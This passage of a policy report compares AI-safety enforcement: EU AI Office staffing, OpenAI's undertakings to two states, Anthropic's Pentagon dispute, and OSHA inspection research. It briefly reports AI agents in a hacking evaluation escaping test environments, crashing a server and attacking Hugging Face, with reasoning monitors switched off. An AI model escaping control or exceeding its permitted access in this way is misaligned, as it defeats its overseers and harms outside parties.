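News reports gave the size of the enforcement team as 34 to 145 people, mostly because they counted different groups. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The other teams do work such as promoting research and the use of AI. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted only the unit that evaluates models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, the non-profit that graded companies' safety frameworks, said about 35 people were working on enforcement.

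The AI Office's compliance and safety teams together have 72 people, about half of its staff. That is probably the best estimate of how many could work on a case against a model provider, although some have other tasks. It is nine times the number of posts California funds to enforce SB 53, but the AI Office also has to cover copyright and technical documentation, and it deals with dozens of providers.

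In July the Commission announced a proposal for 38 more posts, the same number as in the existing safety team. AP described the office as "now expanding" by that number, but the money depended on the EU budget for 2027, as Soares reported. The office therefore began enforcing the act with its existing staff.

Even with the extra posts, the enforcement team may be too small. *EU blir världens AI-polis*, an article in the Swedish business publication Dagens PS, gives an estimate that supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. Adding all 38 new posts to the roughly 35 people Touzet counted would give about 73, around half that number. Adding them to the two teams instead would give 110. The estimate is best read as a rough guide, because it comes from outside the Commission and SaferAI campaigns for stronger enforcement.

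Dagens PS reports that recruitment is slow, largely because the EU's rigid pay scales can't compete with salaries at AI companies. EU rules tie an official's pay to a grade, so the office can't just offer a specialist more. A larger budget would let the office hire more people at the same salaries, which would help more if it needs lawyers than if it needs engineers who have trained large models.

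Outside experts fill some of the gap. The Commission has appointed 60, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, to a Scientific Panel that can alert the office to dangerous models and advise it on testing, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control. Its members serve two-year terms and most work at universities, so they can advise on a case but can't spend months reading a company's logs.

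Taxpayers fund the AI Office through the EU budget. The member states' governments and the European Parliament must agree on that budget each year, so the office competes for money with farm subsidies and regional aid, much as California's enforcers compete with schools. The EU already funds supervision differently under the Digital Services Act, which charges the largest online platforms an annual fee to cover it. The AI Act has no such fee. If each of the 38 new posts cost €150,000 a year, the total would be €5.7 million, a trivial sum for the companies the office supervises.

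### Which duties the EU postponed

While the Commission was preparing to enforce the rules on models, the EU postponed another large part of the act, the rules on "high-risk" AI systems. These systems are used for purposes such as hiring, lending and education, which Colorado's original act also covered. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, most of these rules start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027.

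The duties on general-purpose models stayed as they were, partly because they were already in force. In its proposal for the amending law, the European Commission noted that these duties applied while most of the high-risk rules did not. Few people notice when lawmakers postpone a duty that hasn't begun, and the delay lets companies put off spending. Suspending a duty that companies already comply with is a visible retreat, and it penalises those that paid to comply on time.

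The high-risk rules also depended on technical standards that define compliance and on authorities in each member state to check it, and both were running late. In September 2025 Virkkunen still opposed delaying the rules but stressed that both had to be ready, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, as 高 reports from a European Parliament briefing.

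This gave opponents of the rules a good argument, because it is unfair to make companies follow standards that don't exist. It also meant that governments could help postpone a duty by failing to appoint anyone to enforce it. The rules for AI models avoided both problems, because the Commission enforces them itself and the code of practice was ready before they took effect.

Politics probably mattered too. The high-risk rules affect banks, employers, hospitals and manufacturers across Europe, which can complain to their own governments. The strictest model duties affect only a handful of companies, most of them American. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, before the summer's escapes from test environments, so the escapes can't explain the choice. But they would have made it harder to argue for weakening the model rules afterwards.

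The amending law also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators added this prohibition, which was easy to state and which hardly anyone would defend breaking, while delaying the rules that required companies to build risk management systems.

### Dialogue first

In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and promises to intensify them. It would use formal powers only if these discussions were not enough. Mätzler, who saw the first year from the providers' side, called the approach "very cooperative".

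This is the lower part of the enforcement pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite described, and it suits an office whose staff can't find out everything they need to know on their own. The office escalated when it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after judging that the documents the companies had volunteered were inadequate.

Others worried that the office would never do more than talk. Just before the powers took effect, a group of researchers and campaigners wrote to Virkkunen and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models instead of waiting for a major incident.

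If a small team concentrates on a few companies and spends the winter on two escapes, it has less time for copyright, manipulation or discrimination. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warned in Dagens PS against spending all enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. The August requests covered both safety and training data, which suggests that the office was trying to avoid such a narrow focus. But reading more than 30 sets of replies also takes staff away from the most dangerous models.

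The six months Touzet mentioned end in early February 2027. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic by then, it will have moved fairly fast for a new regulator. If its requests have produced no result by that date, companies may conclude that such requests have no consequences.

### Pressure from Washington

In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on competition between large online platforms. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Dagens PS that the US administration might also treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American business.

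The threat matters because the AI Office, which enforces the Act, is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade with the United States. A fine on OpenAI could lead to tariffs on European cars or steel, and the commissioners responsible for those industries would have a say in the decision to fine. The EU risks losing export income, which could be far larger than the AI Office's running costs or any fine it might collect. Colorado's legislators faced a similar calculation when the federal government threatened their broadband money.

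There is no public evidence that trade worries have stopped an AI case so far. The Commission fined Google despite the likely reaction, and it sent its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic afterwards. But such pressure would be hard to see from outside. It could delay a proceeding from December to January, for example, but so could an official who wanted more time to read the companies' replies.

### How long a large fine takes to hurt

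Ireland is the best-known example of large European fines going unpaid. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters there, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission usually leads enforcement of EU privacy law against them. By the end of 2025 it had imposed about €4 billion in fines, including €1.2 billion on Meta and €530 million on TikTok. It had collected about €20 million of that, or 0.5%.

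The regulator has collected little of the €4 billion in fines, mainly because an Irish court has to confirm a fine before the regulator can collect it, and a company that appeals doesn't pay in the meantime. The regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in September 2021, and in 2025 the EU's top court was still considering whether WhatsApp could bring one of its challenges. The companies may yet have to pay most of the €4 billion.

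Delay still weakens a fine. The hypothetical developer in the deterrence example saves $77 million by skipping a test and faces a $600 million fine. If it pays seven years later and could earn 10 percent a year on the money until then, the fine costs it only about $308 million in today's terms. Compliance is then cheaper only if the chance of being fined is above about 25 percent, compared with about 13 percent without the delay.

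The Commission is in a stronger position to collect fines than the Irish regulator. When it fines a company under competition law, the company normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee while it appeals, and fines under the AI Act should work similarly. The five-year limit on collecting the fine also can't run out during an appeal. But a final ruling can take just as long. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in June 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and the EU's top court upheld the decision in September 2024.

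An AI model may be obsolete within a year, so a company could pay a fine for a model it stopped selling long before. Restricting a model would hurt the company much sooner. If the invented developer earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing two weeks of those sales would cost it about $308 million, as much as the fine it would pay in seven years' time. The loss would also come while the managers who skipped the test were still in their jobs. European businesses that rely on the model would also suffer, so the Commission will probably hesitate to restrict a model except in an emergency.

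## Safety terms in agreements: OpenAI's restructuring and Anthropic's Pentagon contract

The European Commission can fine a developer only for breaking a duty that legislators have already written. A state or a customer can sometimes get a more specific safety term by bargaining for it. In October 2025 OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and it accepted limits on how it makes safety decisions. Anthropic limited how the US Department of Defense could use its models, and in early 2026 the department tried to make the company drop those limits.

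### How an agreement binds

Outsiders can usually sue over a contract only if the parties meant to give them enforceable rights, and courts rarely infer that intent just because a term would benefit the public. If an escaped AI agent stole someone's data, the victim therefore couldn't normally sue for breach of a testing clause, though she could sue over the theft under other laws.

The usual remedy for breach of contract is damages, a sum that puts the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. This works badly for safety terms because if a developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, its customer has lost very little and so can claim very little. The parties can agree on a sum in advance, but courts generally won't enforce it if it is a punishment rather than a fair estimate of the loss. The penalty in the deterrence condition, F, is therefore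 close to zero unless the breach causes harm that the customer can prove.

When money wouldn't adequately make up for a broken promise, a court can order the party to do what it promised and punish it for contempt if it disobeys. The other side can also stop paying or end the contract. Prosecutors can threaten to pursue a criminal charge if a company breaks a settlement, as they did with Boeing.

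### What OpenAI promised two states

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It later ran its business through a for-profit company that the nonprofit controlled. In 2024 it planned to turn that business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and end the nonprofit's oversight of it.

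Charity law gave state attorneys general a role in OpenAI's restructuring. A nonprofit's intended beneficiaries usually can't sue to protect its mission, so the attorney general does it for them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After pressure from Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

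Jennings then stated that she did not object to the restructuring, provided OpenAI kept a list of commitments. Bonta put similar terms into a signed agreement, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Under its central term, the company's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' potential gains. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.

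In September 2026, the groups behind the Not For Private Gain campaign (2026) checked OpenAI's record against each term. The table draws mainly on their findings and the memorandum.

| Undertaking | How long it lasts | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety issues | no end date | the rule is in the company's charter, but how directors apply it is secret |
| Safety committee can require safeguards or halt a release | no end date | its chair testified to two formal requests for delay |
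| Committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings | no end date | Zico Kolter is still chair |
| Nonprofit appoints and can remove the company's directors | while it holds Class N shares | still in force |
| One more director sits only on the nonprofit's board | due within a year | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 |
| Company reports publicly on its progress towards the mission | every year | no report by September 2026 |
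| Senior executives are available to meet California's Attorney General | every quarter | nothing is public |

OpenAI can't end the memorandum alone, but the two sides can end it by written consent. The memorandum doesn't require them to consult the public or ask a court, so a later attorney general with less interest in AI could release the company from the whole agreement.

The nonprofit's control is less secure, because it depends on a special class of shares. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, points out that these Class N shares would let the nonprofit control the company's board even if it sold all of its 26 percent financial stake. But the nonprofit's board can give them up. The safety committee's powers don't formally depend on the shares, but the nonprofit would find it much harder to make the company's directors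 listen if it could no longer dismiss them.

The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in its Class N rights. Bonta would have those three weeks to persuade OpenAI or a court, but the notice requirement doesn't let him veto the change. The nonprofit must also pay for any experts he hires to review it, which protects the review from state budget cuts. The payment requirement covers only these corporate transactions, so Bonta couldn't use it to bill OpenAI for experts to examine the attack on Hugging Face.

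The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and disputes under it go to the San Francisco Superior Court. A judge could probably order OpenAI to keep a specific promise, for example by restoring a power it had taken from the safety committee. Bonta relied on information from OpenAI when he agreed not to object, so he could argue that his agreement no longer stands if that information proves false. But undoing a restructuring after investors have put in billions of dollars would be so disruptive that a court would try hard to find a milder remedy.

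### The undertakings after the Hugging Face attack

The events before the July attack gave both states good reason to ask whether OpenAI was keeping its commitments. According to Not For Private Gain, staff responding to suspicious agent activity traced it to a hacking evaluation on 27 June, but advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its hacking evaluations three days later. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on the evaluations involved.

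Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general secured commitments about exactly this kind of decision. The memorandum's wording only partly supports this, because it restricts what directors may consider, and employees seem to have made the June and July decisions. If the board never discussed the restart, no director weighed profit against safety. The state would then have to show that the directors knew about the earlier escapes, or that the safety committee failed in its duty to oversee OpenAI's model development. OpenAI has not disclosed what the committee knew.

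Bonta's November lawsuit relies on older laws, and neither of its claims is for breach of the memorandum. He is suing both the nonprofit and the company and seeking penalties from each, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Delaware has served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, as Baker reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026), but the subpoena doesn't mean that Jennings thinks OpenAI broke a commitment. Neither office is known to have asked a court to enforce the undertakings.

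Under the older laws, Bonta can seek civil penalties without proving a director's state of mind. He also loses nothing by waiting, because the memorandum preserves his other rights and he could still sue over it later.

Bonta may have used the agreement privately. OpenAI has to give his office "timely information about its operations" for their regular meetings. That duty is vague, though, and the memorandum doesn't require OpenAI to hand over incident logs or report a loss of control. If he had learned enough from the meetings, he probably would not have needed subpoenas.

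In May 2026, after evidence emerged in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups asked Bonta to revisit the deal, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The groups say they speak for some of the public the memorandum is supposed to protect, but it gives them no right to enforce it, so they could do little except ask him to act.

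### How strong is the states' hold?

There is a good case that no state has a firmer hold on an AI developer than California has on OpenAI through their agreement. The agreement bars OpenAI from removing the safety committee's power to halt a release, whereas SB 53 lets a company loosen its safety framework at any time, provided it publishes the change and its reasons.

The difference has already mattered. In May 2026, three months after the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the earlier one. The Preparedness Framework, for example, has outside parties evaluate models and test safeguards, whereas the new one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI didn't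 need anyone's approval to write the new framework, and the committee has the same powers whichever one applies.

The undertakings also rest on charity law. The federal government has been attacking state AI laws, but it would find it harder to attack a state's ordinary power to supervise a nonprofit.

Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen takes the opposite view. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony in May 2026 partly counters this claim. He said that the safety committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that its requests for more data had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. But OpenAI hasn't revealed when this happened, how long the delays were or what worried the committee, so outsiders can't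 tell whether the committee blocked anything the company badly wanted to release.

The committee also depends on people with divided loyalties. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, even after Christiano's appointment. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Christiano is well known for his work on AI safety, so his appointment may matter more than one would expect from counting directors.

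The nonprofit should have enough money to oversee the company. Its stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion, and the company must also provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. The nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. On paper, the committee's budget is better protected than the budgets of California's own enforcers. Yet Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help oversee the company, and the committee's members are part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

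The undertakings specify who makes safety decisions and what they may consider, but leave the decisions to OpenAI's directors. They therefore constrain a board that openly puts profit first much more than one that sincerely but wrongly judges a test to be safe. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign Not For Private Gain, called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan but still contrary to the charitable mission.

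Other states can't easily copy the deal. California and Delaware could bargain because OpenAI had started as a charity and needed their permission to restructure. A developer that began as an ordinary company doesn't need that permission, and OpenAI has less reason to make concessions now that its restructuring is complete. It reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would add many more investors with an interest in faster releases.

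### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense began with a much simpler agreement, a contract. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's model Claude was also running on the department's classified networks. Anthropic insisted that the military not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to run fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

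In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". The department said it had no plans to do either of the things Anthropic feared. It objected to a private supplier having a say in which lawful operations the military carries out. On this view, an officer in a crisis can't stop to ask whether a software company approves.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not have given Anthropic what it wanted, because some of the surveillance it objected to was probably legal. Amodei also argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons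 without human supervision.

In late February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept the department's terms. The department threatened to cancel the contract if Anthropic refused, and either to declare the company a "supply-chain risk" or to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Amodei refused the terms and pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

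On the day of the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Defense Department and some others six months to replace them. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, and the department formally issued it in early March. Congress had created the power to make such designations to keep out suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying.

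### The price of keeping a promise

The contract alone was worth little to Anthropic. If the company had earned the full $200 million over two years, it would have received $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the $14 billion in annualized revenue it reported in February. A company could give that up on principle, and might even gain customers who admired the decision.

The sanctions increased what Anthropic stood to lose by insisting on its terms. The designation stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and Hegseth had at first declared that they could do no business with Anthropic at all. Anthropic told a court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, at least ten times the value of the contract. Anthropic had a reason to estimate its losses high, since it was asking for an urgent order, but many large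 businesses do work for the department, and some might have dropped Claude entirely to be safe. Unlike an ordinary customer that dislikes a term, the government could drive away other customers as well as take its own business elsewhere.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because the department had relied on two statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, suspended Trump's order and the designation made under one of the statutes. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The department could therefore keep Anthropic out of defence contracts, but civilian agencies could use Claude again.

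Both rulings were provisional, and neither court had given a final judgment by the end of April. Anthropic joined the White House accord in September, which suggests that relations had improved, but the accord doesn't cover military use.

Judge Lin's order did not require the department to keep buying Claude or to accept Anthropic's limits. The Constitution may protect a supplier from retaliation, but it does not require the government to buy from that supplier. Anthropic could win completely in court, keep its two limits, and still have no military contract to which they apply.

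### What other developers accepted

Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced it had agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. Sam Altman said the deal reflected the same two principles Anthropic had defended. But the wording OpenAI published allowed the department to use its models for "all lawful purposes" and tied the limits largely to existing law and military policy. After several days of criticism, the two sides added a term barring intentional use of the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

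OpenAI argued that its deal protected people in other ways. It would run the models on its own cloud systems, keep its technical safeguards in place and involve its own security-cleared staff. These measures could work better than a written limit that nobody monitors, particularly on classified networks, where a supplier sees little of what its customer does. They still depend on OpenAI's willingness to refuse a request from a customer that had just shown it could punish a supplier for refusing.

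OpenAI's undertakings to the states should have affected how it decided whether to sign the contract. If the use of its models in weapons and surveillance is a safety issue, its directors had to consider only the mission and ignore the revenue, which they could weigh in an ordinary commercial decision. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether the safety committee reviewed the contract, and notes that the company has never publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security". OpenAI therefore makes the first decision about when its strictest duty applies.

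Anthropic's limits were more definite than OpenAI's undertakings and most of what SB 53 requires. It is easier to establish whether a weapon fired without human involvement than whether a director was thinking about profit. But the Pentagon had other suppliers, so Hegseth could get most of what he wanted without Anthropic's consent. Bonta and Jennings, in contrast, could add safety terms to OpenAI's restructuring because OpenAI needed the deal and had no other attorneys general to ask.

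A statute could prevent a customer from shopping around in this way. If Congress banned the military from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, the ban would apply no matter which company supplied the model, so a developer that refused to allow such surveillance would not lose business to a more accommodating rival.

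## US workplace safety: what cost pressure and inspections do to compliance

AI safety laws are too new to show how a legal duty holds up over decades of recessions and changing governments, but American workplace safety law has a much longer record. Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970, and economists have since measured how injuries change when an employer is short of money and when the government sends an inspector.

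### How the law works

The Occupational Safety and Health Act gives employers a general duty to keep their workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to kill or seriously harm someone. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, adds detailed standards for things like guardrails and wiring. OSHA enforces the law in 29 states, and the other 21 run their own programmes.

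OSHA often inspects a workplace after a worker's complaint, a tip or a serious accident, and it also plans some visits to dangerous industries. The inspector sets a fine for each violation based on the employer's size, the number of workers exposed and the likelihood of a severe accident. In 2025 the maximum was $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a wilful or repeated one. The higher figure is about a sixth of California's maximum fine for AI developers, though most employers subject to OSHA's fines are far smaller than those developers.

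Most employers rarely see an inspector. In 2016, OSHA and its state counterparts carried out 75,000 inspections, covering less than 1 percent of the 8 million workplaces subject to the law (Johnson 2017, draft of *Regulation by Shaming*). Congress funds the federal inspectors through a yearly appropriation.

### When the employer is short of money

Safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) gives the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. Federal investigators partly blamed BP's decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

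Cohn and Wardlaw tested whether this happens more generally, using data for 2002 to 2009. They matched injury records from 25,380 workplaces with the financial accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them. The average workplace had about four injuries a year for every 100 workers.

The first analysis compared the same workplaces over time, allowing for trends in each industry and state. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the following year, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5 percent higher. At an average site with 1,000 workers, a 5.6 percent increase means about two more injuries a year.

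Injuries rose after debt rose, and they didn't predict later debt, so they probably weren't causing it. But bad management could cause both, and Cohn and Wardlaw say this comparison is not strong evidence of causation.

They therefore looked at three events that changed how much cash some companies had, for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent, a windfall for those that had such profits.
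- When credit dried up in 2007 and 2008, companies whose loans happened to fall due had to find the money to repay them.
- As oil prices swung during the decade, oil producers had more or less cash to spend on their other businesses, such as chemical plants.

In each case, Cohn and Wardlaw compared the affected workplaces with similar ones whose owners had not had the same gain or loss of cash. Injuries fell when owners gained cash and rose when they lost it. They calculate that a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow would change injuries by 8 to 12 percent. The tax holiday and the credit crisis were each less than a third of a standard deviation, so the measured changes in injuries were roughly 2 to 4 percent.

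None of the three tests is perfect. The oil test covered 150 workplaces belonging to only 19 companies, and the two groups in the credit test were already following different trends before the crisis. Still, it is unlikely that some other cause produced the same pattern all three times. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports the same conclusion, finding that injuries increase when lenders press a company to cut costs after it breaks the terms of a loan.

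Employers cut back on safety even though injuries are expensive. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the company about $99,000 through effects such as lower productivity, higher insurance premiums and extra pay for risky work. They warn readers to treat the figure with caution, but it is six times the maximum fine for a serious violation. A company that needs cash this month may accept a much larger loss next year. The deterrence condition doesn't account for this, so it probably overstates how well a fine deters a company in financial trouble.

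### When the employer needs to hit a number

Profitable companies also cut corners on safety. Stock analysts forecast the profits of listed companies, and managers know that investors will punish them for falling short. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or only just beat these forecasts with companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. The first group should contain more managers who had cut costs or pushed their staff to reach the forecast.

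Between 2002 and 2011, about one worker in 24 was injured at companies that just met their financial forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*. After Caskey and Ozel controlled for other differences, the injury rate was 5 to 15 percent higher in periods when a company just met its forecast. Those companies had also increased workloads and made unusual cuts in discretionary spending.

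General business trouble doesn't explain this well, because companies that missed their forecasts had fewer injuries, even though their trouble should have been worse. A sudden rush of orders might explain some of it by raising both profits and workloads. According to ISHN's *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations*, the link was weaker in companies with unions, government contracts or insurance premiums that rose sharply after injuries. All three mean worse consequences for a manager who lets safety slip.

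Investor attention can also improve workplace safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors. If OpenAI goes public, as it reportedly plans to, it will face both this scrutiny and the pressure to meet quarterly targets.

Employers had the same general duty in good years and bad, so the increases show that it didn't hold completely under pressure. But the increases are modest, which suggests that most employers under pressure cut back on safety work without abandoning it.

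These studies count injuries, which can happen even when an employer hasn't broken the law. An older study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer OSHA violations, but its sample was small and it didn't follow the same workplaces over time. Still, Cohn and Wardlaw suggest that both results could be true, because a company short of money may cut spending on things that make work safer but that no specific standard requires. An inspector checking for compliance with the standards would then find no violation.

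### What an inspection achieves

Inspectors often visit a workplace because somebody has just been hurt there. Injuries tend to fall after a spike whether or not anyone visits, so a simple before-and-after comparison makes inspections look more effective than they are. From 1996 to 2006, however, California chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random.

*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California randomly chose to inspect with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but didn't. The study counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of employers' own logs, because inspectors often make employers record injuries more fully, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries.

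Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The improvement lasted at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) described the limits of these results. The study covered small, single-site firms in one state. It looked only at random inspections, whereas about half of all inspections follow complaints or accidents. It also couldn't measure how many employers behave better simply because an inspector might come. Several older studies had found no effect, though none used random assignment.

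A larger test by the same three researchers gave a weaker result. From 2001 to 2010, OSHA used a lottery to decide which of the country's most dangerous workplaces to inspect, and the researchers studied 13,251 of them. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by about 3 percent over four years, or 4 percent at the workplaces inspectors visited. The result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07), so the foundation called it highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

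The published paper, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, reports a larger effect from the same programme, with 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years. Part of the gap probably comes from how the two analyses treat the workplaces that OSHA didn't pick. Inspectors visited 24 percent of them within the next three years anyway, so the comparison understates the effect of inspections unless the researchers correct for those visits.

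Each inspection therefore prevented between 0.8 and 2.4 serious injuries. A visit cost OSHA about $3,400, so it spent roughly $1,400 to $4,300 for each serious injury it prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs. Johnson and colleagues also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of visits by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Simply choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have prevented nearly as many. An agency with a small budget can therefore make up for some of the inspections it can't afford by choosing its targets better, if it has decent data about where the danger is.

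### One press release, 210 inspections

OSHA also made its fines more effective at little cost by publicizing them. In May 2009, its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. OSHA didn't make the cutoff public.

An employer fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, but only the first was likely to appear in the local newspaper. The published version of Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used this difference in publicity to compare what happened next at nearby workplaces in the same industry. Those within five kilometres of a publicised employer went on to have 73 percent fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). The effect was smaller further away but still visible at 50 kilometres. Injuries fell as well, according to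 Duke Sanford School of Public Policy's *One press release OSHA violations yields compliance equal 210 inspections*.

Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. In a 2017 draft, he estimated at least 40, so the number depends a lot on the method, but both estimates imply that a press release has a large effect.

Employers seem to respond to bad publicity because of pressure from workers. They improved after a neighbour's bad publicity only where unions were strong, but there employers without a union of their own improved too. Pressure from customers may also matter. Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's violations.

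Publicity might work well on AI developers, because they compete for a small number of researchers who can easily change jobs. Those researchers probably have even more bargaining power than a unionised workforce, if they choose to use it. But OSHA could issue a press release only after an inspection had led to a large fine. California has not publicly fined any developer under SB 53, so it has had little to publicise.

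### The same law with fewer inspectors

Employers still have the general duty that Congress gave them in 1970, but the workforce it protects has grown much faster than the agency that enforces it. The first five rows below come from the 2026 report by the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, as quoted in Common Dreams' *'Death on the Job' Report Details Workplace Safety Decline Under Trump* (2026). The last two come from a letter by Democratic senators, which the law firm Jones Walker summarised in *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*.

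| Measure | Change | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Workplaces covered | +85% | past 35 years |
| Workers covered | +44% | past 35 years |
| OSHA's budget | −10% | past 35 years |
| OSHA's staff | −26% | past 35 years |
| OSHA's inspectors | −16% | past 35 years |
| Inspections | −20% | April–September 2025, against the same months of 2024 |
| Wilful violations found | −42% | April–September 2025, against the same months of 2024 |

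The AFL-CIO and the senators both want more enforcement, but these figures are mostly counts that anyone can check. Based on the first and fifth rows, OSHA has about 55 percent fewer inspectors per workplace than it had 35 years ago.

OSHA had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 110 fewer sixteen months later, by the Labor Department inspector general's count, cited in Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). David Keeling, who now runs OSHA, said in February 2026 that he wanted to start filling 180 vacancies. Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Workplace Safety Chief Calls New Inspectors Top Priority* (2026) traces the shortage partly to a hiring freeze that began in January 2023, under President Biden.

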